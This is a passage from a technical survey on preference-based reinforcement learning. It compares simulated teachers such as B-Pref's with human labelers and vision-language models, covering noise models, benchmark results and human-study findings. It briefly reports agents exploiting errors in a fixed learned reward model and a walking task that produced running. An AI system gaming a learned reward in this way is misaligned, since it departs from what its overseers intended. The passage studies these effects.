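$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls the noise. At 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity it always picks the segment with the larger reward sum. The recency weight $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by shrinking the rewards of earlier steps, unlike the discount factor of an MDP, which shrinks later ones.

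Suppose two segments have returns of 6 and 5, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$. In step 3, the simulated teacher chooses the better one with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^5) \approx 0.731$. A 10% chance of a reversal lowers this to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.269 \approx 0.685$. A 10% chance of a random answer would lower it half as much, because a random answer is still right half the time.

The recency weight can change which of two segments ranks higher. A segment with rewards (3, 0, 0) has a higher return than one with rewards (0, 0, 2.8). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three steps have weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the second segment has the higher weighted return, 2.8 to 2.43. B-Pref's walking tasks use segments of 50 steps, and at the same $\gamma$ the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight.

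B-Pref tests every method with six standard teachers:

| Teacher | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | None |
| Stoc (noisy choice) | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | None |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | Skip, setting 0.1 |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | Tie, setting 0.1 |
| Myopic | ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | None |

The setting of 0.1 means a tenth of what the agent currently earns in an average segment. If the agent averages 800 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment earns 40 on average, so the Equal teacher declares a tie when two segments differ by less than 4 points. If the agent averages only 100 points, the limit is 0.5. The teacher therefore ignores larger differences as the agent improves.

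### Results on B-Pref in 2021

B-Pref has four tasks. In Walker and Quadruped, a robot with two or four legs has to walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The agent receives numbers such as joint angles instead of images.

Lee and colleagues compared two methods. PrefPPO is the training loop of Christiano and colleagues with PPO, which discards old experience after each update. PEBBLE, published in 2021, makes three changes to that loop:

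- Before asking for any labels, the agent explores by seeking out unfamiliar states, so the first comparisons show varied behaviour.
- It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience.
- Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

Both methods in the comparison used the exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries, so these did not cause the difference in their scores. Lee and colleagues averaged the middle half of the ten runs in each setting. They allowed up to 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and 20,000 on the arm tasks.

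PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, with large gains on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but it hardly helped.

On Quadruped, the hardest walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. Ties may help because they mark pairs of segments with similar returns. The Oracle gives the same label whether the returns differ by 0.1 or by 30, so the reward model has to separate nearly identical behaviour. But the Equal teacher applies its threshold with perfect accuracy, which no person could do.

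### What newer methods reach

These scores date from 2021, and some later methods handle wrong labels better. RIME, published in 2024, compares every label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree and reverses those that disagree strongly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran RIME and PEBBLE on all four B-Pref tasks with labels reversed at random. The table shows average returns over five runs.

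| Task | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 864 | 848 | 535 | 363 |
| Quadruped | 268 | 575 | 130 | 313 |
| Button Press | 2,216 | 3,806 | 259 | 2,782 |
| Sweep Into | 850 | 3,467 | 115 | 1,718 |

B-Pref's Mistake teacher has an error rate of 10%. At that rate, RIME's return was about two to four times PEBBLE's on three tasks but no higher on Walker. Returns varied widely between runs. On Sweep Into with 30% wrong labels, the standard deviation of RIME's return was larger than its mean. The table's results can't be compared directly with the 2021 scores, which Lee and colleagues expressed relative to an agent trained on the true reward.

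*TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another. According to Li and colleagues, it withstands error rates of up to 40%, but it needs a few expert demonstrations, which the B-Pref methods don't need.

### What SimTeacher takes for granted

Each of B-Pref's standard teachers has one fault, which shows the effect of each fault separately, but the effects do not simply add up when faults are combined. In the recency example, a purely myopic teacher always prefers the wrong segment. If the same teacher also chooses noisily ($\beta = 1$) and reverses 10% of its answers, its accuracy on this pair rises from 0% to 43%. Lee and colleagues note that their program can combine faults, but they did not test any combinations.

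The teacher also uses a dense reward, which gives a number at every step. It can therefore rank two failed attempts by tiny differences, such as how far the robot's hand was from the button. A sparse reward, given only on success, would make most pairs of failures a tie. A person notices obvious progress but misses small differences. Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards to avoid adding a separate exploration problem. But experts designed these rewards to make the tasks learnable, so each label from an oracle teacher gives the learner some of the benefit of that design work.

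Another assumption concerns how the teacher chooses. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, step 3 is exactly the formula that PEBBLE and PrefPPO use to fit their reward models. The Stoc teacher, B-Pref's only test of noisy choice, therefore chooses just as the learner assumes. Even so, both methods often did badly with its labels. In Zhang and Ying's experiments, some methods learned much worse policies when a linear teacher replaced the logistic one.

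### Why one rationality constant is doubtful

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the units of the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher mislabels 27% of pairs whose rewards differ by 1 point. Multiplying all the task's rewards by ten would reduce that to 0.005%. Lee and colleagues adjusted the skip and tie thresholds because reward scales differ between tasks, but they left $\beta$ at 1 for every task. The Stoc teacher's error rate therefore varies between tasks, and a larger drop in performance on one task doesn't show that noise matters more there.

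Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong value of $\beta$, the teacher's rationality level. Their learner moved through grid worlds with coloured squares and weighed 1,000 candidate reward functions against the teacher's feedback. It either assumed $\beta = 1$, knew the true value, or estimated $\beta$ from a calibration phase in which the teacher answered questions about known goals. When the teacher was very noisy, using the estimate led to much lower regret than assuming $\beta = 1$, and close to the regret from using the true value.

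Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a teacher wrongly prefers a trajectory that is 2 points worse. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, the true reward function gives this answer a probability of 12%, so it remains plausible. If the learner assumes $\beta = 5$, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward function. A low estimate makes the learner cautious. Ghosal and colleagues prove that with a teacher who makes no mistakes, the true reward function fits the answers as well as any other, whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes.

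This result applies only partly to methods like PEBBLE. In the formula, doubling $\beta$ and halving all rewards gives the same probabilities, so a neural network whose reward scale isn't fixed can compensate for a wrong constant without changing which policy is best. It can't do this if $\beta$ differs between teachers, or between easy and hard pairs for the same teacher. A single scale then gives too much weight to some labels and too little to others.

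Some errors cannot be modeled with a constant $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations from teachers who were short-sighted, fixated on the most intense moments, or too optimistic about their chances. Estimating $\beta$ helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, where the best-fitting value varied from one goal to the next. A value estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

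The choice of $\beta$ can also determine which kind of feedback looks best. In the same simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the teacher was noisy, and less informative when the teacher was nearly rational. In a study with seven people, estimating $\beta$ helped with demonstrations but made little difference with comparisons, because the participants' comparisons were so accurate.

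### Errors that depend on the behaviour shown

The Mistake teacher is as likely to misjudge an obvious pair as a close one. Li and colleagues wanted errors that depend on what the segments contain, which they call feature-dependent noise. They simulated several types:

| Type | Pairs that tend to get a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Distance | Segments with similar states and actions |
| VAE | Segments that look similar after a neural network has compressed them |
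| Magnitude | Segments that differ greatly in one feature, such as the force at the joints |
| Margin | Segments to which the current reward model gives nearly equal returns |
| Hybrid | A mixture of Margin and one of the other types |
| Adversarial | Pairs whose wrong labels RIME is most likely to trust |

For the Distance type, the example formula sets the chance of a reversal to $\min(1,\, 1/\lVert\tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2)$, so segments that are twice as far apart get a quarter as many wrong labels. The Margin type depends on the learner's predictions, which a human teacher never sees, so it is more a stress test than a model of human error.

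Margin errors are a problem for RIME because its filter identifies wrong labels by their loss. Suppose the reward model gives the right answer a probability of 95% on a clear pair and 52% on a close one. A wrong label on the clear pair has a loss of $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ and is easy to detect. On the close pair, a wrong label has a loss of 0.73 and a right one 0.65, so the filter can barely distinguish them.

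The most extreme results came from HalfCheetah with 40% wrong labels:

| Type of error | Return of RIME | Return of PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 309 | 234 |
| Distance | 270 | 231 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 |
| Hybrid of Distance and Margin | 0 | 280 |

RIME beat PEBBLE when labels were reversed at random. Under two types of structured error, RIME learned nothing, while PEBBLE, which does not filter out suspect labels, kept learning. RIME did better under some other structured errors than under random ones. On Button Press with 40% wrong labels, it scored 2,907 under Magnitude errors and 1,238 under random reversals. Li and colleagues suggest that wrong labels are easier to detect when they share a pattern.

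Similar segments usually have similar returns, so Distance errors may do little harm on some tasks. On Walker, RIME earned 360 with 40% Distance errors and 120 with random reversals. But on Hammer, a robot-arm task, 10% Distance errors cut its return from 4,058 to 1,378, probably because small differences in movement matter more when a robot has to hit a nail.

Li and colleagues tested six tasks. With 10% wrong labels, and leaving out the Adversarial type, RIME's average return was lower under structured errors than under random ones in 30 of 33 comparisons. For PEBBLE, the count was 22 of 42, about what chance would produce. Structured errors therefore seem to mainly affect a filter designed for random errors, rather than being worse for every learner. A benchmark with only random errors makes that filter look more reliable than it is. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because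 all comparisons on a task share the same five runs with random errors.

The paper concludes that methods without a filter outperform RIME in most settings, but its tables of final returns are more favourable to RIME. Among RIME, PEBBLE and two other methods without filters, RIME had the highest average in about half of the settings on the walking and running tasks and about three quarters on the arm tasks.

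Two details of the study are also reasons for caution. For the hybrid of Magnitude and Margin, the researchers tried several mixtures and picked one for each task and error rate, which could exaggerate the harm. The printed formula for Magnitude errors gives opposite results depending on which segment comes first, so it would reverse half of all labels on average. The researchers must have used an additional rule to reach error rates of 10% to 40%.

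When the researchers told the learner which type of error to expect and how often, it could leave out the most suspicious pairs, and then did better than plain RIME on Walker. Users would seldom know this about a real teacher. No human data went into the design of these error types either, and Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make such errors to future studies.

### Vision-language models as teachers

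A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, gives such a model two images from the agent's experience and prompts it first to describe them, then to choose the one closer to the goal. Unlike SimTeacher, this teacher has no access to the ground-truth reward, so its errors come from what it fails to detect or interpret correctly. Each side of the comparison is usually a single image, which shows position but not movement.

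Li and colleagues measured these errors with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. On Cart Pole, they also trained agents on labels with random errors at the same rate. A return closer to zero is better.

| Teacher | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

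The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, but its agent did far better than one trained on the same number of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so the reward model still learned to avoid large tilts. The 32B model was wrong 7% of the time, but its errors did more harm than random ones. These comparisons are weak evidence because the two larger models had only one run each.

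On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, 46%, 36% and 30% of the three models' labels were wrong, and none of the agents learned the task. In one case, the model judged the ball to be out of view when it was already in the goal. SimTeacher cannot make this kind of mistake, because it reads the ball's position from the simulator.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested ten models on up to ten tasks each, with 100 pairs of images per task. The right answer was the first image in half of the pairs and the second in the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model overall, was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task. Gemma 3 12B scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks. Random guessing would give exactly 50 right answers out of 100 only about 8% of the time, so the model probably gave the same answer almost regardless of the images. CLIP, an older model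 that measures how well an image matches a text, was right only 7% of the time on the drawer-opening task. It nearly always chose the wrong image, an error that more data would not correct.

All ten models are older than the current generation, but newer ones still make errors that depend on the task. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna on three robot-arm tasks. They asked it to compare pairs or to rank groups of three to five images, and measured the agents' success rates over five runs:

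| Teacher's task | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two images, one question | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Compare two images, RL-VLM-F's two questions | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rank three to five images | 74–89% | 40–54% | 7–45% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The same teacher was as good as the oracle baseline at judging the drawer task but much worse at judging the door and button tasks. The test conditions were also favourable. Katkuri and colleagues chose these three tasks after trying several tasks and camera positions, because the models they tested were sensitive to the view and had trouble with grasping. They also made the robot arm transparent so that it would not hide the object, which is impossible outside a simulator.

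Some researchers try to improve the labels. *Preference VLM* (2025) identifies the least reliable ones and has people correct them, while *VLP* (2025) trains its own model to compare whole videos. Chen and colleagues train a network on the labels and count a judgment only if it stays the same when the two images are swapped. Their agents performed noticeably worse without this check.

Yet tests of robustness to these teachers still tend to use random errors. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that labels are ambiguous when one image shows better control of an object and the other shows the object closer to its goal, and that a fixed camera can hide the information needed to choose. To measure the effect of wrong labels, however, the paper replaces the model with an oracle and reverses labels at random. Agents in this test eventually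 did better than those trained on the sparse reward alone, even when most labels were wrong. Because the errors were random, the test can't show how the method would perform with a teacher that consistently misjudges what the camera hides.

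## Human labels compared with simulated labels

Researchers can test whether a simulated teacher can replace people by training the same algorithm on simulated and human labels, then comparing the agents. Christiano and colleagues made this comparison in their 2017 paper on the training loop, and a team at Apple ran a more detailed one in 2024. Other studies have investigated why human labels differ from simulated ones by asking people to judge prepared clips.

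### The 2017 comparison

On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an oracle teacher. Human labels were between half as efficient as oracle labels and equally efficient, depending on the task. At that rate, a method that needs 700 oracle labels would need 700 to 1,400 human labels.

The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human labels did much better than oracle labels. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently made the task easier to learn. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. People were teaching a slightly different goal that happened to help, rather than reporting the hidden reward more accurately than the oracle.

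On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels. Enduro, a racing game, was an exception. An agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it has trouble learning from the game's score. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent beat one trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

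These results are weak evidence because each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. The contractors also worked at uneven speeds, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. A simulated teacher never causes this problem because it answers immediately, so it is unrealistic in its timing as well as its accuracy.

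### Fifty judges for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used a two-legged simulated robot that had to stand, walk or run. Their algorithm was similar to PEBBLE, with an extra training objective that teaches the reward model how the robot's state changes. Training with human labels worked as follows:

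1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps without any labels.
2. The algorithm selects 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people judge each pair. They can choose either clip, a tie or "cannot tell".
3. The majority answer becomes the label. The team discards pairs for which this is "cannot tell" and trains the reward model on 100 of the others.
4. The policy trains on the learned reward for 20,000 steps, and the algorithm then selects new pairs. There are ten rounds of labelling.
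5. After the last round, at step 190,000, the policy keeps training on the finished reward model until step 500,000.

Each agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs. For comparison, the team trained other agents the same way on labels from an oracle teacher. They scored each agent by dividing the task reward it earned by what an agent trained directly on that reward earned at the same stage. They ran each condition ten times, using different random selections of 100 pairs from the human-labelled pool.

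The design requires about 100,000 judgements per task, which came from 2,033 people in 46 countries. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate each task takes 83 to 139 hours of work.

Majority labels from 50 people are also more reliable than labels from one person. If 60% of people prefer the first clip, one person picks it 60% of the time, but a majority of 50 picks it about 90% of the time. Someone training a household robot would seldom have 50 judges, so a single user's labels could differ from the oracle's more than these majority labels did.

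### The first round of labels

The robot has no information about its task until the first labels arrive, so Metcalf and colleagues could use the same clips for both teachers and all three tasks. The table shows the agents' scores after 20,000 steps of training on the first round of labels, and how often the two teachers gave the same label.

| Task | Score with human labels | Score with oracle labels | Identical labels |
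|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

Human labels produced better agents on all three tasks, but only briefly. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the scores for human and oracle labels were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.60 on Stand, 0.56 and 0.54 on Walk, and 0.40 and 0.42 on Run. The early scores also come from agents that had hardly learned anything, so a score of 1.01 on Run means that the agent did as well as one that had just begun training on the true reward.

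Metcalf and colleagues think that ties explain the early advantage. In the first round the robot mostly flails, and many pairs of clips are equally bad, which people often called a tie. The oracle declares a tie only if the two returns are exactly equal, which never happened in that round, so it picked winners based on tiny differences. This fits the earlier result on B-Pref's Quadruped task, where a teacher that declared ties was more useful than the oracle. But Metcalf and colleagues did not train an agent on oracle labels with ties added, which would have tested the explanation directly.

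Ties also make the teachers seem to disagree more than they do. Since the oracle never declared a tie, every human tie counts as a mismatch. If a fifth of the human labels on Run were ties, for example, the teachers' 58% agreement across all pairs would rise to about 73% once ties were excluded.

The share of identical labels was a poor predictor of how similar the agents' scores would be. The teachers agreed least on Run, where the scores differed by only 0.05, and most on Walk, where the difference was 0.18. One reason may be that a wrong label does little harm to the reward model when two clips have nearly the same return, and more when their returns clearly differ. With only three tasks, however, the pattern could be a coincidence.

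### After the last round

Once labelling stopped at step 190,000, the agents trained on oracle labels began to outscore those trained on human labels. The table gives average scores from that step until the end of training.

| Task | Human labels | Oracle labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people are less able to guide a robot once it has nearly mastered its task. By the last rounds, both clips in a pair may show decent walking, and a person cannot see which is slightly better. The oracle detects any difference, so the reward model trained on its labels keeps improving.

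Their other measurements only partly support this explanation. In the last two rounds, the human labels matched the oracle's less often on Walk but slightly more often on Stand and Run, yet Stand had the largest gap in performance. People also agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If two people would agree by chance 40% of the time, these values mean that they agreed 46% and 67% of the time. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons became easier, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation for the gap.

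The agents may also have exploited errors in the reward model. For the last 310,000 steps, the policy trained on a fixed reward model, with no new labels to correct it. Christiano and colleagues had seen agents behave oddly in a similar setup, where all the labels were collected at the start. A reward model trained on human labels may contain more such errors, or errors that reduce the task reward more. Continuing to collect human labels after step 190,000 would show whether the gap closes.

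Discarding the pairs that people disagreed about did not help. The team trained agents on three selections of 100 pairs from the first round:

| Task | Random selection | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the least agreement were the worst training data, as expected. But on Stand and Walk, a random selection was better than the pairs with the most agreement. Pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way may be so obvious that the reward model learns little from them. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the selections with the most and least agreement shared at least 27 pairs, which probably makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

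### A walk that was a run

The agent was trained on human labels to walk, but it learned to run. One of the frames that Metcalf and colleagues published shows both of its feet off the ground. Agents trained on these labels still averaged 0.80 on the task's reward, so the mistake was not apparent from the score.

The labellers may not have made a mistake. Metcalf and colleagues took their instructions for this task from Christiano and colleagues, who had told people to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right and then at how high it was. These criteria don't distinguish walking from running, so people who followed them had no reason to object to running. A high rate of agreement with the oracle would therefore not show that the robot had learned to walk.

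The choice of score also favours the oracle. The same reward produced the oracle's labels and scored the agents, but the people never saw it. Suppose people are satisfied with a robot that stands with slightly bent knees, but the reward deducts points for this. An agent trained on their labels would score badly even if it did exactly what they wanted. The gap of 0.35 on Stand could reflect poorer teaching, a different idea of what standing means, or both. Asking people to compare the finished agents would help separate these explanations, but Metcalf and colleagues report no such test.

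### Whether simulated labels are good enough for development

Metcalf and colleagues write that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate PbRL methods". Ablating a method means removing one component at a time to see which ones matter. Elsewhere, however, they warn that conclusions about PbRL algorithms drawn from simulated labels may not hold for people.

Development mostly consists of comparing versions of a method and keeping the better one, so a simulated teacher is good enough if it ranks the versions as human labels would. The study cannot show whether it does, because the team tested only one algorithm. That algorithm scored 0.96 on Stand with oracle labels and 0.61 with human labels. If another method scored 0.90 and 0.75, a developer who used only the oracle would reject it, even though it did better with human labels. Such reversals seem most likely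 between methods that treat ties differently or that rely on fine distinctions late in training, because the two teachers differed most in these respects.

The results cover only one algorithm on one simulated robot, with a panel of 50 judges. In that setting, oracle labels were a good guide to how learning would progress while labelling continued, but they overestimated the final result, greatly on Stand and moderately on the other two tasks. This limits their usefulness, since papers on PbRL usually report an agent's performance at the end of training.

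### People judge where a segment leads

Mistakes and ties are not the only reasons why human labels differ from an oracle's. An oracle adds up the rewards within a segment and ignores what comes next. Under the rule that Knox and colleagues propose, people instead add up the suboptimality gaps in a segment, so they judge how far its actions fall short of the best ones. If transitions are deterministic, this sum is

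$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

$V^*$ is the highest return available from a state. The formula therefore compares the best return possible before the segment with the rewards collected during the segment plus the best return possible after it. Knox and colleagues call this the regret of a segment, which is different from the regret of a learner.

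Suppose a van loses 1 point on every move except the one that reaches its destination, which earns 50 points. From ten moves away, the best possible return is $50 - 9 = 41$. In one segment, the van drives three moves towards the destination. It collects −3 and can still earn 44, so the regret is $41 - (-3 + 44) = 0$. In another, it drives three moves away. It also collects −3 but can now earn only 38, so the regret is 6. An oracle labels this pair a tie because the two segments have the same total reward. If people choose by regret, with a logistic rule, they prefer the first segment 99.8% of the time.

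The two rules can also give opposite results. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The second car loses points for the scrape, so the first has the higher return within the clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, while coins, roadblocks and brick roads had smaller effects. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who had not understood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret rule fitted these preferences better, since people considered how promising the start and end positions were as well as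 the rewards in between.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, later used the same kind of game. It included four control groups that compared segments from games with deterministic transitions, without any attempt to influence their answers. Always predicting a preference for the higher return was right for 49% to 60% of answers, depending on the group, while always predicting a preference for the lower regret was right for 56% to 73%. The lower-regret rule did better in every group, by 7 to 15 percentage points, but was still wrong about more than a quarter of the answers.

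Most PbRL methods assume that the teacher compares returns. An oracle and all six B-Pref teachers do this, with small modifications, so benchmarks that use them test the methods on labels that fit the methods' assumption. When Knox and colleagues trained on human labels, a learner that assumed people compare regret tended to produce better policies than one that assumed they compare returns. Their participants knew the exact rewards, unlike people judging a real robot, so how people judge more complicated behaviour remains uncertain.

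How much the rules differ depends on which segments the teacher sees. If transitions are deterministic, the rules agree on two segments that start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Comparing whole episodes, as dueling posterior sampling does, therefore removes much of the problem in deterministic environments, but comparing clips of one or two seconds from different moments does not.

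Judging by regret can also give the learner information that an oracle's labels lack. On the EarlyTerm tasks, the learner could not tell from an oracle's labels whether every step should earn +1 or −1. A teacher who compares regret prefers the van that approaches its destination if each step earns −1, and the van that stays away if each step earns +1. The learner can use this information only if it assumes that the teacher judges by regret.

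### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret rule assumes the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends. People may instead imagine what this particular agent would do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to swerve would prefer the inland one. The paper's preference model replaces $V^*$, the best possible return, with the return the labeller expects the agent to earn.

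To test whether such beliefs matter, they recruited 259 people for a study with a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally.

People who had seen the car crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen it drive well ($p = 0.015$). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that, ignoring ties, a random person from the first group was more cautious than a random person from the second about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered only 46 people per group, after the team removed over 100 participants who failed attention checks,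 and it included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs can change labels, but weak evidence about how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

Dandekar and colleagues then used a simulated teacher to measure how much a teacher's wrong beliefs could harm an agent. The agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth 200 points, past two cliff squares worth −200 points each. It sometimes took a random action, and the teacher judged its trajectories using an assumed rate of random actions that could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

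| Rate assumed by the teacher | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, but when the actual rate was 10%, it was better to assume a perfect agent. Underestimating the agent could do more harm than overestimating it. A perfect agent lost 6.21 points when the teacher expected it to act randomly 30% of the time, while the worst overestimate, in the last column, led to a loss of 3.55. For clumsy agents, some of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the averages.

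The team also proved a bound on how much the teacher's errors can hurt the agent in a simple case with single-step segments, noiseless labels and a separate choice of action for each state. If the teacher's estimate of an action's value is wrong by $\delta$, the agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best agent that any labels for the same pairs could have produced. The bound is loose, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ an error of 1 point allows a loss of up to 100.

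An oracle's labels depend only on the clips. A human teacher sees the agent improve during training and may grow more tolerant of risky behaviour. If so, the same pair of clips could get different labels early and late in training, an effect that none of B-Pref's standard teachers reproduces.

### Teaching people to answer like the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers more like the assumed model, instead of making simulated teachers more like people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the return rule and the regret rule. They displayed each segment's return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate that quantity, or changed the wording of the question. The table shows how many answers each rule predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

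| Method | People per group | Return rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but this is impossible in practice because it requires the true reward. Teaching worked for both rules within the same game, but only the return rule carried over to a new game with different rewards. Regret is harder to calculate, and people who had learned to calculate it said they had more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, since the control group's answers already fitted the regret rule quite well.

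Changing the question takes almost no effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised the accuracy of the return rule by about 10 points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not make the regret rule more accurate. In a version of the game with random transitions, two alternative questions changed the accuracy of their target rules by +1.6 and −4.7 points, neither of which was statistically significant.

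These results are less certain than the number of labels suggests because the groups were small. Each person gave as many as 50 answers, and the statistical tests treated these as independent observations, although answers from one person tend to be similar. Many participants also failed the comprehension and attention checks, and the researchers removed 33 of 60 people from the experiment on wording. In the first teaching experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people who had learned the return rule but only 1 of 11 who had learned the regret rule, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

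After people had learned the return rule, their labels fitted it much better, but a learner that assumed the same rule seldom found a near-optimal policy. The labels could not determine the constant in the reward because too few segments in the data reached the end of an episode. Adding 50 computed comparisons in which only one van reached its destination improved the results considerably. The choice of segments was therefore as much of a problem as people's judgement.

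These experiments also suggest that the 2017 labels may not have been typical. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they added that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation. Like the question about immediate outcomes, both instructions encourage people to judge by the return rule. The contractors' labels may therefore have resembled the oracle's more closely than the labels of people who simply say which behaviour they prefer.

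## Testing on single replies from language models

When a clip is a complete episode, it matters less whether people judge it by its events or by where it leads. Most tests of preference learning on language models use complete episodes, with each comparison consisting of a prompt, two complete replies, and a judgement of which is better. Asking people is slow here too, so researchers use stand-ins for human judgement. Some use a language model as the annotator, some use a fixed reward model to generate every label, and some score reward models on sets of comparisons with known answers.

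### A decision problem with one step

The state is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole reply $y$, and the episode ends with a reward $r(x,y)$. The reply does not affect the next prompt. Statisticians call this setup a contextual bandit.

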